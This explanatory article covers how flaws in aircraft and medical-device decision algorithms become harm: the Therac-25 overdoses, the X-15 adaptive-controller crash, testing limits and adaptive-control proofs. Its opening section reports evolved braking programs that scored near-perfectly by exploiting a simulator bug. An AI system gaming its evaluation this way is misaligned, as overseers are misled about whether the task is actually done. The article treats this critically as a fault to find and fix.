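# Decision algorithms in aircraft and medical devices: how known flaws become real risks, and how they are bounded before use

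## How a flaw on paper becomes a risk in use

A decision algorithm is software that turns measurements into an action or a recommended action. In aircraft, these algorithms move control surfaces and warn pilots of approaching traffic. In medicine, they set insulin doses, control radiation beams and suggest treatments. Engineers write some by hand, derive others by numerical optimisation and train others on data, and any of them can contain a flaw. Most flaws hurt nobody, because someone finds them in a proof, simulation or test, or because another part of the aircraft or device catches the error. Much of safety engineering in both fields consists of finding flaws early, limiting the harm they can do, and reporting them to the people who decide whether and how the algorithm is used.

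### An evolved braking controller

*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998) describes how Robert Feldt used genetic programming to write control software for a system that stops landing aircraft. Genetic programming scores a population of programs, builds the next generation from parts of the better ones, adds some random changes and repeats. In Feldt's system, the aircraft hooks a cable on the runway, the cable pulls tape off two drums, and a computer sets the brake pressure on the drums. After every 10 metres of cable, the program uses the length run out and the drum's speed to set the pressure for the next 10 metres. It has to stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres. It must not load the cable with more than 360 kilonewtons, decelerate the pilot at more than 2.8 g or exceed the strength of the airframe. A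 simulator calculated each landing and added up penalties, so a perfect program would score zero.

Nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, which was suspicious for a hard problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes with Feldt among its many co-authors, says the programs produced a braking force too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the simulator scored an enormous force as the gentlest possible stop. *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (Feldt, 2002) gives a different mechanism. The programs returned "not-a-number", the value computers use for the result of an undefined calculation, and the simulator mishandled this value and recorded success with no energy spent. The earlier account is probably more accurate on the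 detail, since the experimenter wrote it himself and much nearer the time. In both accounts, the fault was in the simulator and the high scores had nothing to do with braking.

Feldt found the fault by tracing one simulated landing. He repaired it, checked the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment. His published results make the problem appear much harder. The best of 80 programs failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the worst failed 3,609.

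### The conditions for harm

For a flaw like this to injure someone, five things have to be true together:

1. The algorithm has a flaw.
2. Conditions arise that trigger it.
3. The algorithm has authority: its output can move a control surface, change a dose or otherwise act before something else can stop it.
4. No effective safeguard is present. A safeguard is a part of the system, separate from the decision algorithm, that prevents or limits harm when the algorithm errs.
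5. People are exposed to the result.

Feldt's programs had the flaw, and soon the whole population relied on triggering it. But the programs weren't controlling a real brake or stopping a real aircraft.

Suppose an airfield had installed one of these evolved programs. Repairing the simulator and evolving a new program would remove the known flaw but not any unknown ones. The airfield could also narrow the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the algorithm may act. In Feldt's later tests, the programs tended to brake light, fast aircraft too hard, and with heavy, fast ones they overloaded the hook or ran out of tape. Refusing those landings would make the conditions that trigger a failure rarer, provided that someone enforces the limit and the tests identified those conditions correctly.

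Limiting the program's authority reduces the harm it can do without correcting its errors. A valve could cap the brake pressure, but a cap low enough to protect a light aircraft could let a heavy one run off the end of the runway. The safeguard might instead be a separate device with its own accelerometer, which releases pressure whenever deceleration passes 2.8 g. That would protect against too much braking but not too little. (Engineers call a safeguard run-time assurance when it monitors a controller's commands during operation and replaces or alters unsafe ones.) Finally, the airfield could run its first trials with unmanned aircraft and a clear runway. The program would fail just as often, but its failures would destroy equipment instead of killing people.

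A rough formula ties these together:

rate of harm = rate at which the flaw produces a dangerous output × probability that the safeguard then fails × probability that someone is then hurt

If a program gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 landings and the safeguard misses one such command in 1,000, an uncaught error occurs once in a million landings. This calculation depends on how often the safeguard fails when the program has just erred, which can be far more often than on an ordinary day. If the program and the safeguard both depend on the same broken speed sensor, the chance that the safeguard fails may be close to one, and it adds almost no protection.

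A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to injury or death under bad but possible conditions. An aircraft still moving fast with little tape left is in a hazardous state, and whether anyone dies depends on what lies beyond the runway. The bug in the program is a cause of the hazard. Reading the program alone may not reveal how the bug causes it, because the program works in a closed loop, where the algorithm and the aircraft (or patient) continually affect each other. Every brake command changes the speed that the program reads 10 metres later, and a stop that uses the full length of tape involves more than thirty such commands. Later commands can correct an early error or make it worse.

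Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, as the 10,000 test landings did. Validation checks that those requirements are the right ones. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) noticed that the limit on hook force existed only for certain combinations of mass and speed. He asked whether the customer really wanted this or a limit that varied smoothly, and whether light aircraft would ever arrive at very high speed. The simulator's validity was also in doubt because it left out the inertia of the hydraulics and the stretch of the tape. A program could therefore pass every simulated landing and still meet conditions on the runway that the tests did not include.

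### Severity classes and probability targets

No design removes every risk, so regulators and manufacturers have to decide how much is acceptable. For large passenger aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) bases the permitted probability of a failure on the severity of its effects.

| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
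| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work for the crew; possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins; a crew too overloaded to rely on; or serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million) |
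| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) |

In this table, "hazardous" names one severity class and is narrower than the general idea of a hazard. Besides meeting the numerical limits, a design must ensure that no single failure is catastrophic. Designers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight, regardless of its probability, and show that the aircraft survives. The FAA also treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement and generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough.

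Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimated that a one-in-a-billion failure target implies about a one-in-ten chance of a single such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The target is not unreasonable, since an aircraft has many critical systems. They also noted that the figure, as the rules then stated it, excluded software faults. For software, regulators rely on development assurance, which means disciplined and documented specification, review and testing. This approach becomes harder to apply when the software is learned from data.

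Medical-device makers work from an international standard, ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). It has no counterpart to the one-in-a-billion figure, and each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. To estimate it, the manufacturer traces the sequence of events from a source of harm, which the standard calls a "hazard", through a situation that exposes somebody to it, called a "hazardous situation", to the injury.

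Software rarely touches anyone, so it is important to follow the whole sequence from flaw to harm. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device regulation, points out that a wrong number on a display cannot hurt a patient directly, but is one link in a chain of causes. It can lead to an overdose if a pump acts on it, but is only a nuisance if a nurse checks it against a second instrument. Probability is harder to rate than severity, and the companion guidance, ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), covers risks whose probability cannot be estimated.

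### How much testing can prove

The obvious way to get a probability is to run the system for a long time and count failures. Suppose it runs for *n* hours with none. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

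Doctors know this as the rule of three. The article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate is no more than about 3%.

For a target of one failure per billion hours, the rule requires about three billion failure-free hours. That is roughly 340,000 years of continuous operation for a single system, or 340 years for a thousand copies. A failure during that time increases the hours required.

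Other statistical approaches do not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the software, *n* failure-free hours leave an even chance that the next failure comes within another *n* hours. Repairing bugs as they appear is not enough either, because the bugs that cause the most frequent failures turn up first and the remaining ones are rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) took a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth, and assumed that it would keep improving at that pace. To reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, its developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and at ten inputs a second the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years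 to appear.

If a simulator runs 1,000 times faster than real time, about 340 machines can complete three billion hours of testing in a year. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that simulation had made very extensive testing feasible, but questioned whether the test equipment could be trusted. In the braking experiment, three billion hours in Feldt's first simulator could have produced a perfect record for programs that did not brake aircraft. Feldt had called the evaluation environment "a single point of failure" in the development process. Simulated cases must also come up as often as they do in service, and nobody knows those frequencies well for rare combinations of weather, equipment faults and human behaviour.

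Testing can support only a modest claim about reliability, so stronger claims need other methods. Redesign helps when someone has found a specific flaw, but the repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers need fresh evidence that it hasn't. Proof can cover every case in a formal description of the system, including cases too rare for any test to reach. But as Littlewood and Strigini argued, a proof applies to the description, which may differ from the real aircraft or patient.

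Safeguards change the size of the number that testing has to establish. Take a decision algorithm that errs dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours, and a safeguard that fails on at most one in 10,000 of those occasions. Together they give one uncaught error per billion hours. By the rule of three, the algorithm needs 300,000 failure-free hours, or about four months on a hundred test rigs, and the safeguard needs 30,000 failure-free trials. Both are expensive and both are possible. (Confidence that both bounds hold at once drops to about 90%.)

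Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the safeguard's failures do not cluster where the algorithm's do. A second program written for the same job is unlikely to meet this condition. On 22 of Feldt's 10,000 test landings, 79 of the 80 programs failed. He also combined the ten best programs in threes and let the majority decide. In the trio that gained most, the best single program failed on 559 landings and the vote failed on 444. If the three had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 100. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for every version. Feldt thought his programs did badly with light, fast aircraft because they made poor use of the aircraft's mass. A device that measures deceleration directly and releases the brake at 2.8 g does not need to know the mass, so it would avoid that weakness.

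## Therac-25: the same bug with and without hardware interlocks

Comparing two radiotherapy machines of the 1980s, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, comes close to isolating the effect of a separate safeguard. Both had the same fault in the software that handled changes to a patient's prescription, but only the Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that guarded against it. The fault blew fuses on the Therac-20, but on the Therac-25 it exposed two patients in Texas to fatal doses of radiation.

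Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, developed the Therac-20 with a French firm, CGR. They built it by adding a computer, for convenience, to an older CGR machine that could run without one, and they kept the older machine's hardware protections. AECL then designed the Therac-25 around computer control, and eleven went into use in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents that followed, using lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

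### Two beams and one turntable

A medical linear accelerator produces a narrow beam of high-energy electrons. Doctors treat shallow tumours with the electrons themselves. For deeper tumours, the machine converts the electrons into X-rays. The Therac-25 did both, and a turntable rotated the right equipment into the path of the beam. It had three positions:

- **Electron:** magnets sweep the beam across the treatment area, which spreads it to a safe concentration.
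- **X-ray:** the electrons strike a target and produce X-rays, which then pass through a cone-shaped filter that evens out the beam. The filter absorbs so much that the machine needs about 100 times the electron current used in electron mode.
- **Field light:** a mirror and an ordinary lamp show the operator where the beam will fall. The beam should be off, so this position has no ion chamber, the sensor that measures the dose.

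The main hazard is running the beam at the high current used for X-rays while the turntable is in the wrong position, so that no target or filter stands between the electrons and the patient. Makers of such machines traditionally prevented this with interlocks, which are switches and circuits that physically stop the beam unless the right parts are in place. On the Therac-25, software moved the turntable and also checked its position.

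### Six overdoses

An ordinary single treatment delivers about 200 rads (the rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation; 100 rads make one gray). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The Therac-25 delivered far more than 500 rads to small areas of six patients' bodies.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Loss of a breast and of the use of an arm |
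| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; death from cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer and skin grafts; minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; death from complications five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 when AECL re-created the fault | Brain injury; death three weeks later |
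| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Chest burns; death from complications in April |

Three of the six patients died from the overdose or its complications, although the last of the three already had terminal cancer. The doses are uncertain. When clinics simulated the faults, the results varied greatly because the software started the beam at different pulse rates on different machines.

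The operators had little chance of noticing an overdose. In the first Tyler accident, the machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's documents explained only as a "dose input 2" error. The console showed 6 units delivered out of 202 because the radiation had overwhelmed the ion chambers, which then gave a reading far below the true dose. With the video monitor unplugged and the intercom broken, the operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up to find help. Such stops were routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator testified that her training had left her believing an overdose was virtually impossible.

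### How fast typing defeated the software

The Therac-25's program ran several tasks at once, and they passed information to each other through shared memory. This made it vulnerable to race conditions, faults in which the result depends on which task acts first. In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that the prescription called for electrons, moved the cursor up to change the entry and quickly returned to the bottom of the screen. Leveson and Turner explain the sequence from AECL's own description, which they say leaves some questions open:

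1. When the cursor first reached the bottom line, the keyboard task recorded that data entry was complete. The mode at that point was X-ray.
2. The set-up task loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the magnets that bend the beam. This took about eight seconds.
3. During the wait, the set-up task was meant to look for edits. It looked only while a certain flag was on, and it switched the flag off after the first of several delays, so it missed any later edit.
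4. The operator changed the mode to electron and returned to the bottom line before the eight seconds were up. The screen showed the new mode, and another task moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The set-up task finished with the magnets, found data entry marked complete and moved on. It still had the X-ray settings, and no part of the program compared them with the turntable's position.

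When the operator switched on the beam, the patient received a concentrated electron beam at high current. AECL later changed the program to keep the flag on until all the magnets were set. The company also added a variable that recorded whether the cursor had left the bottom line.

After the March accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April, and the second overdose followed on 11 April. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54, which depended on how fast the operator typed the edits. An AECL engineer who tried the same edits could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. Operators get quicker with practice, so the trigger probably became more common as the machine stayed in use. A careful tester typing slowly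 could have missed it indefinitely.

### The counter that rolled over

The 1987 Yakima overdose had a different cause. The operator had turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, and a "set" command should have moved it back for treatment. While the machine waited for everything to be ready, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable called Class3 on each pass. Another task read Class3 and checked the turntable only if the value was not zero.

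Class3 occupied one byte of memory, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. On every 256th pass, the count therefore went from 255 back to 0 and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment. The program did not detect that the turntable was still in the field-light position and turned on the beam at full energy with only the mirror in the way. The prescription was for 86 rads in total.

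AECL's repair was to store a fixed nonzero number in Class3 on every pass instead of adding one.

### The same fault on the Therac-20

News of the Tyler accidents reached Therac-20 users informally, and some began testing their own machines. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's Joint Center for Radiation Therapy, could not reproduce the fault at first, but two months later he linked it to a recurring problem at his centre. The centre trained students on its Therac-20, and whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, before the trouble disappeared for months. New students made many mistakes at the console and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger experimented with their editing sequences, found that certain sequences coincided with the blown fuses, and traced the problem to the fault already known from the Therac-25.

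The Therac-20 had protective circuits, independent of the computer, that monitored the sweeping of the electron beam. When the software got the set-up wrong, these circuits kept the beam from turning on. The machine also had mechanical interlocks. AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25, since the computer could do the monitoring. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20's fault injured nobody. The missing safeguard is the only condition for harm that clearly differs between the two machines.

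This was not a controlled experiment, since the accelerators differed in design and their programs were not identical. Only the editing fault is documented in both machines, so the comparison cannot show how the older machine's circuits would have handled the counter fault. The evidence for the editing fault is direct, however, because Borger could connect what a student typed with what the hardware did.

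The interlocks also hid the fault. Fuses had been blowing in Chicago ever since the centre acquired its machine, but nobody connected them with the software until patients in Texas had died. AECL's engineers had reused Therac-20 routines for electron mode on the Therac-25, apparently without their own quality assurance manager knowing. Any confidence they drew from the older machine's record was misplaced, because that record depended on the protective circuits as well as the software. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) argues that software is safe or unsafe only within a particular system. The blown fuses prevented overdoses but did not show that the cause was a programming error, so a safeguard is more useful if it records why it acted and somebody investigates.

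### The 1983 safety analysis

AECL had analysed the Therac-25's safety in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a dangerous event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They attributed computer errors to faulty components and to random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. They also noted, correctly, that software does not wear out, but the editing fault and the counter could each cause an overdose without any wear.

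The tree gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ (one in 100 billion) that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode. AECL justified neither figure. If the first was a rate per hour, supporting it by the rule of three would take 300 billion failure-free hours. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even with no failures, 2,700 hours of use would show only that the failure rate was probably below one per 900 hours.

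Another unsupported number delayed the discovery of the faults. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL suspected a faulty microswitch on the turntable, though it could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. It also told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was not certain of the cause.

Three months after the Yakima hospital received these modifications, a patient there developed striped burns. The physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement was one reason the staff had not believed the machine was responsible. They X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. In February 1986, less than four weeks before the first Tyler overdose, AECL wrote that the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury and that apparently no similar injuries had occurred.

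AECL's later safety analysis did include software, but gave every software failure the same rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour. Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning one failure rate to every possible fault in a car. An outside consultant also inspected the code as part of this work. He or she found no errors in the functions that controlled beam scanning and energy selection, but the code was too complex for the inspection to give much confidence in them. AECL therefore added interlocks for both that did not depend on the computer.

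Leveson now rejects assigning any probability to a specific software flaw, arguing that anyone who knew enough about the flaw to calculate its probability could repair it. This is a strong objection to AECL's figure of 10⁻¹¹. It is weaker against a bound such as one failure in 900 hours, which comes from observed running time and does not depend on assumptions about particular flaws.

### Which corrections would have caught an unknown fault

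The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986. In February 1987, after the second Yakima overdose, US and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. AECL issued the fifth and final revision of its correction plan that July.

| Correction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Repair the editing and counter faults | Removes known faults |
| Make 23 other software changes | Removes errors found in review; some changes add software interlocks, which bound other errors |
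| Disable all editing keys except cursor up, backspace and return | Removes some ways of triggering faults |
| Add a hardware circuit that stops the beam after one excessive pulse | Bounds the dose from any fault that the ion chambers register |
| Add the same shutdown in software | Bounds the dose, provided that this part of the software works |
| Block the beam when the turntable is at field light or between positions, and improve the position checks | Bounds the effect of any fault that leaves the turntable there |
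| Link the turntable to the bending magnet, so that X-ray mode requires the target and filter | Bounds the effect of a mismatch between beam and turntable |
| Add a sensor that shows operators the turntable's exact position | Bounds errors, if operators look at it |
| Make operators re-enter all the data after any dose-related stop | Bounds the harm by preventing quick repeat exposures |
| Replace coded messages with clear ones and correct the manuals | Helps operators recognise a fault |
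| Add a foot switch that operators must hold down while certain parts move | Bounds the effect of unwanted movement |

Before these changes, the machine shut off the beam only after three high readings in a row. This took 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver a massive overdose.

AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler, which hospitals had not yet received, would have prevented the 1987 Yakima overdose. If so, safeguards designed for one fault would have stopped another that nobody had found yet. There is some reason to doubt this, because the planned shutdown circuit relied on the ion chambers, and the turntable had none in the field-light position. The FDA judged the plan insufficient and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable as well.

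A turntable interlock alone probably would not have helped in Tyler, where the turntable had moved correctly to the electron position but the beam settings were wrong. It would have directly addressed the problem at Yakima. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent position sensor in September 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one that November. AECL had not fitted it when the Yakima patient arrived in January 1987. The Canadian regulator had also asked that dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment. AECL responded by reducing the permitted retries from five to three.

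### Whether the bug caused the deaths

The Tyler patients would not have been overdosed without the editing fault, but the Therac-20 had the same fault, so it was not enough on its own to cause a death. Most early accounts were therefore incomplete, because they blamed only a software error. The editing fault also cannot explain the 1987 Yakima overdose. Nobody has established which faults, if any, caused the first three accidents, though Ed Miller of the FDA thought the counter was probably responsible for the Hamilton accident.

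The FDA knew of further problems by then. Certain editing keys could start the beam, and when a prescribed dose was very small, the machine could substitute a different value without alerting the operator. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing flaws one at a time could not make the machine safe, because complex software always has another flaw. They attribute the accidents to the whole system: AECL removed hardware interlocks, trusted unrealistic risk assessments, used poor software engineering practices and had no procedure for following up accident reports.

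The evidence for these factors is uneven. The Therac-20 provides a direct comparison for the interlocks, and the failure to follow up reports is well documented. Tim Still, the physicist in Marietta, asked AECL in June 1985 whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it, and its engineers replied that this was impossible. His patient sued that November. Yet Hager recalled AECL's staff telling him in March 1986 that they knew of no overexposures. US law did not then require hospitals to report such injuries. The evidence about AECL's software engineering is weaker. One person wrote the program over several years and left little documentation, but Leveson and Turner could not learn the programmer's background or see the company's development procedures.

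The Therac cases suggest an order of priority, which addresses the objection that a systems explanation names too many causes for engineers to know where to start. Independent safeguards come first because they can work against faults that nobody has discovered. Repairs must follow because each safeguard covers only the hazards its designers foresaw. Miller took a similar view of the corrected machine in 1987, writing that the FDA could not be certain it had found every software problem that might produce a wrong dose, but was confident that the added safety features would prevent a catastrophe.

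## Self-adjusting flight control: the X-15 crash and the Rohrs counterexample

An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs, so the settings that make an aircraft uncontrollable may not arise until a particular flight. The Therac-25's faults, by contrast, were in its program from the start, and a tester could in principle have found them before the machine treated any patients.

The most important setting is usually the gain, which is how strongly the controller reacts to an error. If an aircraft rolls one degree per second faster than the pilot asked, and the controller moves the tail surfaces half a degree to correct it, the gain is 0.5. The aircraft responds sluggishly if the gain is too low, and oscillates if it is too high, because the controller overcorrects the error and then overcorrects the result. The right value depends on how hard the air pushes on the surfaces,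 so a gain that suits thin air can be far too high in the denser air at lower altitudes.

### How the MH-96 set its gains

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that the US Air Force and NASA flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air, before gliding back to land. A typical flight lasted 12 minutes. On the first two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96.

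NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked:

1. A simple electronic model turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation. The model responded with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll.
2. The controller compared this with the rate that the aircraft actually achieved, multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly.
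3. A "gain changer" kept raising the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability. If the oscillation grew beyond a preset size, the gain changer lowered the gain again.

The controller therefore found the highest usable gain by detecting when the aircraft began to tremble. It needed no measurements of airspeed or air density, and its designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data. Over 65 flights, the X-15-3 responded to its pilots nearly the same way in almost all aerodynamic conditions. The improvement was greatest during re-entry, when conditions changed most.

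The flights also revealed two weaknesses. Pilot commands and stray signals could register as oscillation in the gain changer, which then lowered the gain at a bad time. The gain could also rise above the critical value, making the aircraft's motions grow instead of dying out. NASA blamed this second problem on mechanical nonlinearities and electrical saturation. Engineers had already found related problems on the ground, including play in the control linkages and limits on how fast the surfaces could move. A surface moving at top speed falls behind its commands, so its corrections arrive after the aircraft has begun to swing back, and they amplify the oscillation.

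High altitude made this worse. The surfaces had almost no air to push against, so the gain changer drove the gains to their maximum, and the aircraft could begin its descent with gains far too high for the denser air below. The MH-96 could also move the surfaces through their full travel in pitch. Its actuators could move them only part of the way from a trim position, but another loop moved the trim position as well.

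### The loss of X-15-3

Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force took off on the aircraft's 65th flight on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15-3 |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbs the electrical system, and continues for nearly three minutes |
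| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights |
| 10:31:40 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre begins; it goes beyond the specified bank angles, and the nose starts drifting slowly to the right |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes direct control of the small steering rockets with a separate stick |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
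| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive at 45 degrees |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins to oscillate, driving the control surfaces to the limits of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The final oscillation was a limit cycle, meaning that it settled at a fixed size because the control surfaces were already moving as far and as fast as they could. It began seven seconds after the aircraft came out of the spin, and the aircraft broke up 17 seconds later. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from the oscillation destroyed it.

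Pilots were supposed to disengage the MH-96 when they switched to the separate stick, and the evidence indicates that Adams forgot. If he had disengaged it, the oscillation probably would not have occurred. Protection against a known fault in the controller therefore depended on an overloaded pilot remembering a step while his instruments were giving unreliable information. His main attitude indicator also had two modes, and he seems to have read it as if it were in the other mode.

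The ground team had evidence of trouble well before the spin. All the telemetry became erratic one minute after launch, and a member of the team told the flight controller that the pilot appeared to be having a control problem. But the flight controller kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if the ground team had aborted the mission when it had clear signs of malfunction. They also trace the accident to management, which had not required environmental tests of the wingtip experiment because the experiment did not count as critical to flight.

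Two reconstructions give the controller different roles. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the simulation. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak, dived, spun and developed a limit cycle. Adams had recovered from the spin, but the simulated aircraft did not. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same failure and completed its manoeuvre.

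This simulation shows that a large loss of control effectiveness could have produced much of the accident, but not that such a loss occurred. The team had no recorded flight data and worked from the radio transcript. They claim that a modern controller would have completed every X-15 flight safely, but one simulated failure is far too little evidence for that, and a better gain law would not have corrected a misread instrument. Orr, Statler and Barshi later used reconstructed flight data and simulation of the MH-96. They describe a combination of power, control and instrument failures that also affected the pilot's decisions. Their account of the whole accident is better supported. The controller still matters in it, because the limit cycle produced the loads that broke up the aircraft.

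As of 2014, the X-15 crash was the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). That record is hard to interpret without knowing how many hours such systems have flown.

### Model-reference adaptation

The MH-96 raised its gain by rule of thumb. In the 1970s, control theorists developed update rules with proofs of stability. One family, model-reference adaptive control (MRAC), compares the aircraft's response with the desired response from a mathematical model and changes the gains to reduce the difference.

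A small example shows the method. The "plant" is the system under control, *u* is the control signal and *y* is the measured output, perhaps a rate of rotation. The command is *r*, and *m* is the output that the reference model would produce:

- Plant: dy/dt = −y + 2u
- Reference model: dm/dt = −3m + 3r
- Controller: u = ky + gr
- Error: e = m − y
- Gain updates: dk/dt = γye and dg/dt = γre

The designer knows the form of the plant equation but not its numbers. The constant γ sets the speed of adaptation. If *y* is positive but lower than the model's output, the error is positive and *k* rises, which increases the control signal.

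Substituting the controller into the plant equation gives dy/dt = −(1 − 2k)y + 2gr. This matches the reference model exactly when k = −1 and g = 1.5. The proof of stability combines the tracking error with the distance of the gains from these ideal values:

V = ½e² + [(k + 1)² + (g − 1.5)²]/γ

Differentiating *V* and substituting the update rules makes every term containing the unknown gain errors cancel, which leaves

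dV/dt = −3e²

This is never positive, so *V* never grows. The error and both gains therefore stay bounded, and a further step shows that the error tends to zero for any bounded command. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) give the same argument for a similar plant in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*.

The proof does not require the gains to reach their ideal values. With a constant command, any pair of gains that satisfies 2g = 1 − 2k produces the right final output, and many wrong pairs therefore look correct.

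### The Rohrs counterexample

The proof assumes that the plant equation is complete, but real aircraft have actuators, flexible structures and small delays that a simple model leaves out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, added some fast dynamics to the plant above and kept the controller unchanged. Engineers write the result as a transfer function, which gives the ratio of output to input at each frequency:

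y/u = [2/(s + 1)] × [229/(s² + 30s + 229)]

For a sine wave of frequency ω, *s* stands for iω. The first factor is the part of the plant that the designer knows about. The second equals 1 for a constant input, so it has little effect on slow movements. Its transient response is also well damped and dies away in about a third of a second, so an engineer might reasonably leave this factor out.

The simulations began with k = −0.65, g = 1.14 and γ = 1. If these gains never changed, the system would be stable. In fact, applying the standard stability test to the full plant shows that any fixed *k* between about −17 and 0.5 would be safe. The researchers then applied the command

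r(t) = 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t)

They chose 16.1 radians per second, about 2.6 cycles per second, because at that frequency the output lags the command by 180 degrees and therefore falls when the command rises. The output cannot follow the reference model, so the error never disappears.

The update rule turns this persistent error into ever-growing gains. Suppose the error is *a* sin ωt and the output contains a constant *b* plus a wave *c* sin ωt. Their product is

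ye = ab sin ωt + ac/2 − (ac/2) cos 2ωt

The two waves average to zero, leaving the constant ac/2. The controller adds up this product over time, so the gain acquires a term (ac/2)t, which grows for as long as the waves last, in a direction determined by the sign of *a*. Rohrs and colleagues call this an infinite-gain operator, because an error of limited size can produce an unlimited change.

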